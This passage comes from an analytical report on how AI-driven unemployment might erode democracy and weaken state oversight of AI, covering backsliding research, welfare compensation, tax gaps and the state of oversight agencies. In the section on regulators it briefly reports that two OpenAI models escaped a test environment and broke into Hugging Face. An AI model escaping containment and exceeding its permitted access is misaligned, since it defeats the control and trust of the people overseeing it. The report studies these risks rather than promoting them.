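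Every country with a leading AI company is well above that level except China, which is not a democracy. Greece's more recent experience with unemployment is also reassuring. Its unemployment rate reached 27% in 2013, higher than the worst figure in Amodei's forecast for AI, and it has continued to hold competitive elections.

Coups ended many of the democracies in the older research, but the usual threat today is an elected leader who weakens the courts and the press. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied this kind of backsliding in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 and found 23 cases, which lasted nine years on average. The age of a democracy gave no detectable protection, and national wealth gave at most a little. Inequality predicted backsliding more reliably than either.

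The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. In any given year, the estimated chance that a democracy was backsliding was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden (26.4), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. These figures include years when backsliding was already under way. New cases began in only about 1% of country-years (23 of about 1,900).

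At the estimated rate, if AI raised the American Gini coefficient by 5 points, a very large change, the annual chance of backsliding would rise from 8.4% to about 11%. This assumes inequality causes backsliding. Rau and Stokes found the link in more than 100 versions of their analysis, including one that followed the same countries over time. They also consider it unlikely that backsliding causes inequality, and incomes became more equal under some backsliding leaders, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia. Another factor that changes along with inequality could still explain part of the link.

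They suggest that inequality contributes to backsliding partly by increasing polarization. People who feel left behind lose faith in institutions and come to despise the other party, and then tolerate a leader who breaks the rules to keep that party out. Inequality still predicted backsliding after they controlled for polarization, so polarization is probably not the whole explanation.

None of the main results in this research is an estimate of what unemployment does to democratic survival.

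| Research | Economic measure | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* | Change in output | Votes and seats for extremist parties |
| Przeworski and coauthors | Income per person and whether it is falling | End of democracy |
| Rau and Stokes | Inequality after taxes and benefits; output per person | Backsliding |

This gap matters for AI because technological unemployment could rise while output grows. The first two studies would count such a period as good times. Rau and Stokes would count it as dangerous only if incomes became more unequal after taxes and benefits, which depends on whether the government replaces lost wages.

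Democracies can also backslide without high unemployment. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. It listed the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy among the new cases. American unemployment was below 5% at the time. If AI causes mass layoffs in the United States, they will affect a democracy that V-Dem already considers weakened. However, V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes American elections as largely unaffected so far.

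### How often democracies recover

Von Knebel warns that once a democracy starts to become more autocratic, it has only a one-in-five chance of averting breakdown. The figure comes from Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), and more recent counts are slightly worse. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief lists 99 episodes of substantial decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of the 84 with known outcomes, 9 (about 11%) avoided breakdown. Since 1994, 8 of 49 (16%) have avoided breakdown.

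The claim is therefore roughly right but can easily mislead. An episode is counted only if the decline becomes substantial, so a government that attacks the courts and backs down within months may never appear. A democracy's chance of avoiding breakdown at the first sign of trouble is better than one in five, though nobody knows by how much. Fifteen of the episodes since 1994 were also unresolved in 2023, so the share that avoided breakdown could end up anywhere from 13%, if all fifteen end in breakdown, to 36%, if none do.

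V-Dem also defines breakdown more broadly than the end of competitive elections. It includes countries that still hold multiparty elections but no longer on fair terms. Oppositions sometimes win such elections, as Zambia's did in 2021.

That is one reason why breakdown is often temporary. Since 1994, democracy has returned in 54% of the cases where it had broken down. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that the average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. It also found that 70% of all declines in the last 30 years turned around, but this includes countries that were never democracies. According to V-Dem, recovery is more likely where courts stay independent and the opposition unites early, and it becomes almost impossible after ten years.

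Many democratic recoveries don't last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90% failed to hold their restored level of democracy for five years. The only two that held it, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies in the sixth year. This is a strict test, since a country can slip below its restored level and still be a democracy. But Bianchi and colleagues give good reasons why recoveries fail. Leaders who undermine democracy leave behind loyal judges and repressive laws, and the coalitions that defeat them are often reluctant to give up the extra powers they inherit. The United States fits the pattern too. V-Dem's 2025 brief listed it among democracies that had recently avoided breakdown, and a year later V-Dem listed it as declining again.

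As with the aftermath of a banking crisis, even five years could be too long if AI became dangerous in the meantime.

### Rulers who needed their people

All of this evidence comes from a time when governments needed most of their citizens, which von Knebel gives as one reason rulers shared power at all. For example, most European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars, when governments wanted willing soldiers and higher taxes. If machines can fight and work, the past resilience of democracies may be a poor guide to the future.

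But democracy does not necessarily depend on the conditions that created it. The United States ended conscription in 1973, a decade after Britain, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. This is only a partial test, because both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers. Von Knebel also notes that skilled people remain a bottleneck in AI development, and that the need for taxes to pay for wars could continue to give citizens some leverage.

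#### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and governments then get most of their income from AI rather than from people's work.
3. Powerful institutions have invested in people's education, health and rights largely because productive people made those institutions richer and stronger.
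4. Once that return disappears, they invest less, and people who have no work or taxes to withhold can't force them to continue.

The resource curse is the theory that oil wealth makes governments less accountable. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a long general strike will empty its treasury, but if it gets 80% from oil, only a strike by oil workers will. Political scientists call countries that rely on such income rentier states. Their rulers can do without most people's taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

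Norway, the obvious counterexample, found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service, so oil may endanger democracy mainly where institutions are weak, which would be encouraging for today's older democracies. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's work or taxes.

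The resource curse is itself disputed. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, often from before they produced oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Many oil-rich autocracies were already autocracies before they had oil.

AI may also differ from oil in how easily its owners can move their wealth. According to one theory that von Knebel reviews, elites resist democracy most when they can't move their wealth to avoid taxes. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move some of its business abroad, so its owners might have less to fear from voters. But this would also make it harder to tax them to support people without work.

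The third premise is the weakest. Governments also spend money on people because they vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them. Defenders of the argument can reply that votes are secure only while officials and soldiers are willing to respect them, and that AI might replace those people too. That scenario would require far more than a rise in unemployment and would probably come later.

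#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader case that covers culture as well as the economy and the state. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's wishes fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
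3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to influence laws.
6. If all of them drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to affect their own future, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

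The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is also the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people's unplanned influence is easy to overlook because no society has been without it. The closest comparison they offer is rentier states, but even the most autocratic of these need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, as automated security forces would not. AI might also draft and interpret laws that people can no longer understand without its help.

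One objection is that healthy institutions would correct failing ones. For example, if AI impoverished workers, voters could make the state redistribute the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, because people who once paid for the state would now depend on it, giving it power over them. They show that redistribution carries a risk, but not that the risk is worse than leaving people without an income. Many people already rely on public pensions without losing their political rights.

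*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. That assumption is doubtful if the losses provoke a reaction. Angry voters could restrict AI, and unrest or a slump could reduce the investment that pays for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to overcome such resistance, since those that hold back would fall behind. This is plausible if one country acts alone, but less so if the main AI powers agree on limits.

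In both arguments, as in Carvalho's, people would lose power because nobody needed them, whether or not they rioted or voted for extremists. Parliaments and elections could continue in form, so the counts of democratic breakdown might not rise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the share of income that goes to workers would be a better warning sign. They put it at about 60% in the United States, where it has been fairly stable for more than a century.

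## Whether income support prevents political damage, and who could pay for it

A government can replace some of the pay that people lose with their jobs. If lost income is what drives voters to extremist parties, generous benefits might let a country go through mass unemployment without much political damage. But governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they would have to pay for those benefits just as that revenue fell.

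### Unemployment benefits and dismissal rules

Benefits reduce what people lose when they become unemployed, while strict dismissal rules make people who still have jobs less afraid of losing them. *Does unemployment matter?* (Vlandas and Halikiopoulou, 2018) tests whether either policy weakens the link between unemployment and the far-right vote, using 98 national elections in 24 European countries between 1991 and 2013. It defines the far right broadly, covering nationalist parties that campaign mainly on immigration, from UKIP to Greece's Golden Dawn.

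On average, unemployment had no detectable effect on the far-right vote. The estimated effect was smaller where the replacement rate, the share of a worker's previous pay that benefits replace, was higher. In the model, each extra point of unemployment adds (0.75 − 1.43 × replacement rate) points to the far-right vote. A five-point rise in unemployment therefore adds about 2.3 points if benefits replace 20% of pay, but only about 0.2 if they replace 50%.

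The evidence for this formula is weak. Both of its numbers are only marginally significant, and the pattern vanished when the researchers gave each country its own baseline. The pattern therefore comes from comparing high-benefit countries, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, with low-benefit ones, such as Greece and Poland, and these countries differ in many other ways. Even with these baselines, however, the far-right vote was about 1.6 points lower for each 10-point increase in the replacement rate. Benefits may therefore reduce the far-right vote whether or not unemployment is high.

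The findings on dismissal rules are inconsistent. Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2016) studied three rounds of European Parliament elections and found that unemployment raised the far-right vote where either benefits or dismissal protection was low, and had no effect where both were high. In the later study, dismissal rules weakened the link only in countries with few foreign-born residents.

Neither policy does much for the young people whom firms have stopped hiring. Dismissal rules don't protect a graduate who has never had a job, and in many countries unemployment benefits require a work history. Strict dismissal rules can also make it harder for people without jobs to find one.

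*Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, by Foster and Frieden, examines left- and right-wing populist parties in 187 Western European elections between 1990 and 2017, along with surveys of individual voters. In the surveys, an extra 1% of GDP spent on unemployment benefits and job programs was associated with a drop in the chance of voting for a populist party from 10% to about 5%. That drop is surprisingly large, even though 1% of GDP is a lot to spend on such programs, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the spending caused it. In a later version of the research, Foster (2022) reports that the link between benefit cuts and populist support was stronger among people who had been unemployed, as one would expect if lost income matters.

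Support for the long-term unemployed has become less generous. According to Foster and Frieden, in 2001 a single person in the EU who had earned the average wage received about 43% of it after 18 months without a job. By 2018, this had fallen to 31%. Technological unemployment may last longer than unemployment in a recession, so these later payments could matter more than the first few months of benefits.

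### EU money for poorer regions

Governments often send more money to places that are struggling, so a simple comparison can make the money look useless or even harmful. EU regional funds allow a better test because eligibility stops at a boundary. Two neighboring towns may have the same factories and problems, but only one is in a region that qualifies for large grants.

*Populist voting and losers' discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) compared Italian towns on either side of such a boundary. More EU money lowered the populist vote in the 2013 general election by about 9% of its average. If the average had been 30%, this would be a fall of 2.7 percentage points. The money also lowered turnout by 9 percentage points, according to a VoxEU column by the researchers, which is harder to explain. Perhaps some discontented voters stayed at home instead of returning to the established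 parties.

The effect also appeared outside Italy. In *Paying Off Populism*, Gold and Lehr (2025) studied European Parliament elections from 1999 to 2019 and found that the main EU program for poorer regions cut the vote for right-wing populists by about 2.5 percentage points, or 15% to 20% of their vote. They also found that trust in democratic institutions rose. A press release on idw, a German science news service, puts the effect at half a percentage point for every €100 of funding per person.

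Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020), in *It's not about the money*, made a similar boundary comparison in Britain and found that EU funds had no effect on support for the EU in the 2016 referendum. These findings are all compatible, because people may lose interest in populist parties without crediting the EU. Still, the British result suggests that governments can't count on voters to reward them for spending.

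These programs pay for things such as roads and business investment, so their results are weak evidence of whether monthly payments to the unemployed would work as well. Public services may matter as much as either kind of spending. Leonardi and Fregoni (2024) found that populist voting in Italy was clearly linked to hospital closures but only weakly linked to the cost of losing a job. A government that closed hospitals to pay for unemployment benefits might gain nothing politically.

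### Populist voters in generous welfare states

*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) provides the main evidence against the idea that compensation prevents a backlash. It combines 20 rounds of an international survey and compares countries' use of early retirement, public services and labor regulation. These policies made little difference to how workers exposed to new technology voted. Where there was an effect, more spending and regulation were associated with more exposed workers voting for populists of the left and right. This doesn't show that compensation backfires, because governments may have spent more where workers were already angrier.

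The studies also cover different people. Many workers in Gingrich's exposed group still had jobs, and unemployment benefits pay nothing to a clerk who is still employed but has lost status. IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary of Gingrich's argument, explains that lost income moves people to the left and lost status moves them to the populist right. If so, benefits could make up for lost income without restoring lost status.

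Foster and Frieden cite research showing that Swedes whose relative incomes fell because of welfare cuts were overrepresented among supporters of the Sweden Democrats. Sweden seems to be an obvious example of a generous country with a strong radical right, but cutting benefits can anger people even where they are still better than in neighboring countries.

Partial compensation may also fail if voters judge their income against what they had expected, as they do in a model by Tabellini and coauthors. Suppose someone used to earn $50,000 and now has $35,000. A safe politician offers a guaranteed $5,000 in benefits, while a risky one offers a 10% chance of getting the old income back. The gamble is worth only $1,500 on average, but only the gamble could remove the feeling of having lost out, so a disappointed voter may take it. In the model, the risky candidate proposes lower taxes and wins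 the support of both very rich and very disappointed voters.

### What people get from work besides pay

Jacobs's survey addresses more directly whether money could make up for lost work. In June and July 2026, the polling organization More in Common questioned 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, the AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

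Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by what they valued most about their jobs. In the survey, Jacobs also asked them what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, starting at 60% of their current pay and rising to 120%, and how they would spend their time if they lost their jobs but had a basic income.

| Main motive for working | Share of workers classified | Would refuse 120% of their pay | Common plan with a basic income |
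|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | Volunteering or caring for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | Leisure, rest or travel (79%) |
| Community at work | 23% | 17% | Volunteering or caring for others (51%) |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | Paid work or starting a business (55%) |

The motives were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between office and manual workers, but varied more by country. In the United States, 38% of classified workers put pay first, compared with 19% in Denmark, where the welfare state is more generous. The groups overlap more than the table shows, because about a third of these workers gave their top score to more than one motive. Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those motives the fewest workers had rated so highly.

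One worker in five would keep working even if offered 120% of their pay to stop. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers but would not fully compensate them. The same answers give supporters of income payments some encouragement, since slightly more than half of workers would quit for 80% of their pay and about three-quarters would for 100%.

Refusing the offer doesn't always mean loving the work. Among people who work mainly for pay, 14% also refused, perhaps because they expected a raise or doubted the guarantee would last. Jacobs tested the first explanation and found that young workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, would quit for less than older ones. The offers were also hypothetical, and choosing to leave is different from being laid off. Someone who would happily accept 80% to quit might still resent an employer who replaced them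 with software and a government that sent them the same amount.

#### Political reactions to expected harm

People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry had a more negative view of AI's effect on politics. Among people who work mainly for pay, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected harm was associated with a view 0.41 standard deviations more negative, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 in the other groups. This fits Jacobs's theory that people who value work for more than money react more strongly to losing their work. But both measures are opinions about AI, so a general dislike of the technology could explain much of the link.

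People who expected AI to take their own jobs tended to view its political effects less negatively than others did. Many of them thought AI would be good for their industry as a whole.

In the British part of the survey, the link between expected harm and seeing the system as rigged was strongest among people motivated by status and weakest among those motivated by community, though these differences could be due to chance. Support for redistribution also rose with expected harm among those who worked mainly for pay or for purpose.

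None of the four groups became more likely to support right-wing or populist parties as expected harm to their industry rose, and people motivated by purpose or status became less likely to support them. This may be because right-wing parties governed the United States and India at the time, so voting for them was hardly a protest. Jacobs stresses that the survey can't establish causes. For example, a bad job may lead someone to care only about the pay.

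The survey therefore supports the claim that payments would leave some losses uncompensated, but it doesn't show that those losses would drive people to populist parties.

### A budget after a ten-point fall in employment

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine how governments could raise money if AI did most of the work. Rich countries rely on labor income as their main source of revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that it could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

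A hypothetical country shows how large the gap might be. It has 100 adults, and 70 of them work for $60,000 each. Wages come to $4.2 million and profits to $2.8 million, so output is $7 million. The government collects 20% of profits and 40% of wages, counting income tax, payroll tax and taxes on what workers buy. This brings in $2.24 million, all of which it spends.

AI then replaces 10 of the workers. If 4 people were already looking for work and all 10 join them, unemployment rises from about 5% to 19%, close to the top of Amodei's forecast. The government loses $240,000 in taxes on their wages. If it pays each of them half of their old wage, tax-free, it spends another $300,000. That leaves a budget gap of $540,000, almost a quarter of what the government used to spend.

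The $600,000 that employers no longer pay in wages becomes profit for them or for the companies that sell them AI. If output grows by 10% and none of the growth goes to wages, profits rise by another $700,000. The deficit depends on how much of this extra profit the government can tax.

| Growth in output | Extra profit | Tax rate on extra profit | Revenue from it | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
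| None | $600,000 | 0% | $0 | $540,000 |
| None | $600,000 | 20% | $120,000 | $420,000 |
| 10% | $1.3 million | 0% | $0 | $540,000 |
| 10% | $1.3 million | 20% | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 10% | $1.3 million | 40% | $520,000 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $2.7 million | 20% | $540,000 | $0 |

Growth helps this budget only if the government taxes the proceeds. At the old rates, a dollar that moves from wages to profits brings in half as much tax, so output would have to grow by 30% to close the gap. If the government taxed the extra profit as heavily as it taxes wages, 10% growth would almost be enough.

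The real gap could be larger or smaller. If AI also cut the pay of the 60 remaining workers by 10%, the government would lose another $144,000 in taxes on wages, even if unemployment rose no further. It would also lose more if AI mainly replaced well-paid office workers, who usually pay higher tax rates. But some displaced workers would find new jobs, and the government might use AI to provide its own services more cheaply.

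### What governments could tax instead

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) mainly recommends shifting the tax burden away from labor. It suggests that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers. These taxes reach the owners of AI companies when they spend their profits. But rich people save much of their income, so the revenue may arrive late. A consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, unless the government returns enough of it in benefits.

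Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish AI services that people buy for themselves from AI that firms use in production. A tax on an AI tutor falls on a family's consumption, while a tax on the AI that designs a factory's machines makes the factory less productive, which leaves less output to tax later. A general tax on robots or computing power would fall on both uses.

In a later stage, AI systems might act on their own and use a growing share of the economy's resources. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch. If people tax too much now, the systems grow more slowly and people get less later, so the best tax rate depends on how much they value the future compared with the present. This stage would involve far greater change than a ten-point fall in employment.

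New taxes can take years to introduce. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments adopted modern income taxes and value-added taxes in response to major economic changes, but sometimes late. Firms could lay people off much faster than a parliament could agree on a new tax system.

The profits may also be in another country. If American chatbots replaced call center workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government would lose the taxes on their wages, while most of the profit would go to companies in the United States. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that most countries' tax revenues could be at risk in this way. It proposes a worldwide tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies. Governments would have to cooperate on the tax, and the countries where those companies pay tax now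 would have a reason to resist.

### When job losses would lead to austerity

AI job losses don't have to lead to austerity if output grows, the government can tax the gains, and lenders will cover the gap until the new revenue arrives. In the example with 10% growth and a 20% tax on the extra profit, the deficit is about 3.6% of output. Many rich countries have borrowed more than that in a bad year. But if the jobs never came back and the government never raised taxes, it would need to borrow a similar amount every year.

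Austerity is more likely where the profits go abroad, where the government can't borrow, as in Germany after 1930, or where the owners of AI companies are powerful enough to block new taxes. To close its $280,000 gap through spending cuts without reducing the new benefits, the government in the example would have to cut its original spending by 12.5%, almost as much as Germany's national government did under Brüning.

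A government might also cut the benefits. The OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits* describes how governments save money by tightening eligibility, paying benefits for a shorter time and requiring people to look for work or retrain. These measures make some sense when there are jobs to find. Bell and Korinek advise against work requirements if AI causes technological unemployment, because people could lose support for failing to find jobs that no longer exist.

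Countries that host the leading AI companies would be best able to avoid spending cuts, because they could tax more of the profits. If they cut spending anyway, that would be largely a political choice. Countries that lost jobs without gaining the profits might have to cut spending even if their voters and governments wanted to protect the unemployed.

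## What AI oversight needs from a state, and how political upheaval could damage it

A government cutting spending to pay for unemployment benefits would save almost nothing by closing its AI testing agency. The American agency gets $10 million a year, about one dollar in every 700,000 of federal spending. Premise 4, that weakened governments lose the capacity to oversee AI, therefore doesn't depend mainly on budgets. A well-funded agency can still fail if its experts leave, companies refuse to show it their models, or ministers suppress its findings.

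### The parts of oversight capacity

Institutional capacity has at least seven parts, and different oversight tasks depend on them.

| Part | Task that depends on it | What upheaval could do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Testing models for dangerous abilities | New leaders dismiss specialists, or specialists leave |
| Money | Paying for staff and computing power | Budgets shrink or arrive late |
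| Legal authority | Licensing, fines, orders to withdraw a model | A divided parliament can't pass new laws |
| Access to companies | Testing before release, learning about incidents | Companies stop cooperating with a government they expect to fall |
| Independence | Publishing unwelcome findings | Leaders delay or bury reports |
| Continuity across elections | Following up audits, comparing new models with old ones | Each government reorganizes the agency |
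| International agreements | Shared tests, common limits, checks on other countries | Governments withdraw, or partners expect them to |

Having more of one part seldom makes up for lacking another. For example, an agency with 100 engineers but no access to unreleased models can test only released ones, and hiring another 100 engineers won't change that. Upheaval could therefore disable an agency by destroying a single part. But each of the main AI overseers already lacks an essential part, so upheaval would do less additional harm to them than to an agency that had every part.

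### The overseers in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities and recruited specialists despite paying less than private firms. However, the institute can't compel companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists other things British oversight lacks, including mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

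The European Union has more legal authority but fewer staff. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

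An agency can also have legal power without knowing when to use it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

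The US testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its advice. Its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

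The center also has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at about one-sixth. The figures differ mostly because Transformer includes a temporary loan that raises the center's funds to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

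The White House also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The September text gave no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several on December 3, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

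Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

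The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

Voluntary promises checked by auditors depend little on the state, so they might survive political turmoil better than a government agency would. Auditors could keep working through a change of president. But companies may keep their promises partly because they fear the government will otherwise impose rules, and they have less reason to fear this when the government can't pass laws.

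### What populists do to expert officials

The best evidence on how populists treat officials comes from Italian towns. *A Costly Commitment*, by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, uses data from 1998 to 2020 to compare towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Luck matters a great deal when the result is 50.5% to 49.5%, so the two groups of towns should be similar on average, whereas towns that elect a populist by a landslide may differ from others in many ways.

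The researchers measured turnover as the number of senior managers who joined or left in a year, divided by the number of managers. A narrow populist victory raised this figure by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.24. In a town hall with eight managers, that would mean about three arrivals and departures a year instead of two. The increase came from forced departures rather than resignations.

The share of managers with a university degree also fell by 13 percentage points, or about one manager in a team of eight. The share of public contracts that ran over budget rose by 5.3 points.

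Bellodi and colleagues attribute these results to the kind of promises populists make. Voters who distrust politicians want simple commitments they can easily check, such as a border wall or a guaranteed income. Experts who point out that a promise is unaffordable or unworkable make it harder to keep, so populists replace them. An AI tester who reported that a model was too dangerous to release could be replaced for the same reason under a president who had promised to win a race with China. A populist who had promised to restrain AI companies would have less reason to silence that tester.

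The study has weaknesses. A degree is a crude measure of expertise. The populist mayors were less likely to be incumbents, and newcomers from any party may bring in their own managers, though that doesn't obviously explain why the new managers were less educated. The researchers also looked for effects at arbitrary margins of victory, where there should be none, and found them in roughly a fifth of the tests. Chance alone should produce fewer, although no false margin showed effects on more than three of the five outcomes.

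The study's broad definition of populism includes Forza Italia, a center-right party that led several national governments. This breadth makes the findings more useful for the argument about AI, because unemployment has a clearer effect on the populist vote than on the far-right vote. A populist party that accepts democratic rules could still drive out the officials that AI oversight needs.

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) covers 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020. Fifteen years after such a leader took office, output per person was an estimated 10% or so lower than it would otherwise have been. Courts and other checks on the government typically weakened too. The researchers identified the populists by reviewing about 1,500 leaders of 60 countries and more than 20,000 pages of academic writing (described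 in a shorter version of the paper, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2024).

One of their methods, synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison country from a weighted mix of real ones. If Argentina elected a populist, the mix might be 50% Chile, 30% Mexico and 20% Spain (invented figures), with the weights chosen to best match Argentina's path before the election. The method can't fully rule out that a country that elects a populist was already heading for trouble that its comparison country wasn't.

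Weaker courts would matter for AI oversight because regulators depend on courts to enforce their orders, and officials depend on courts to challenge unlawful dismissal by a minister. But this research doesn't measure technical agencies, which could keep working while the courts decline.

#### The American testing center

The American center's recent history resembles the Italian pattern in some respects. President Biden's administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*,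 2026), and the center still had no permanent head in November.

In June, officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. More recently, they asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

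The British experience partly supports the optimists. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister, and Transformer counts such connections among the institute's strengths. Close ties to political leaders probably do less harm when the agency can still publish.

The center still tests models, and the administration has renegotiated the older testing agreements and added new ones. American unemployment was low throughout, so these events suggest how politics can damage an AI agency but don't show that job losses would cause the damage.

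### Laws, access and money

Legal authority may be the hardest of the seven parts to destroy. Repealing a law usually takes a majority, so a parliament too fragmented to pass new rules would also struggle to repeal existing ones. The EU's powers would probably survive a political crisis in any one member state. But if a crisis came before the British government had passed a law, Britain might never get the powers its parliamentary committee wants.

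The EU relies on national authorities to supervise many of the companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and medicine. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the European Commission which authority would be their contact point. Turmoil in a member state could stop it from enforcing its share of the EU's AI rules, even if the AI Office in Brussels carried on as before.

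Voluntary access is more fragile. A company might show an agency its unreleased models because it trusts the staff and expects to deal with them for years. If a new government replaces those staff, the company may fear leaks or political favoritism and stop sharing. No court could order the company to resume, because it would have broken no law.

In June 2026 a U.S. House committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI security center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish and could help it attract staff. The bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million, far below the $100 million in another draft bill. But putting the center into law doesn't by itself oblige anyone to publish its reports or follow its advice.

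The main danger from budget cuts is that experts may leave, since funding is easy to restore if they stay. In February 2025, there were reports of planned cuts at the American institute, though the government had not confirmed them (Fortune, 2025). Even a threat of cuts can make specialists look for other jobs, and AI companies pay more than governments do.

### Agreements with other countries

Some oversight tasks require governments to cooperate. If one country licensed its most powerful AI systems and another did not, companies could move their riskiest work to the second. Governments therefore need to know whether their partners will keep an agreement after the next election.

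Suppose each election has a one-in-four chance of producing a government that withdraws from an agreement. The agreement then has a 42% chance of surviving three elections (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If upheaval raises the risk to 40% per election, that chance falls to 22%. A partner that expects withdrawal has less reason to accept burdensome limits.

The Paris climate agreement illustrates this risk. The United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, as the presidency changed parties. Funke and colleagues also found that countries' trade and financial ties with each other typically weakened under populist leaders.

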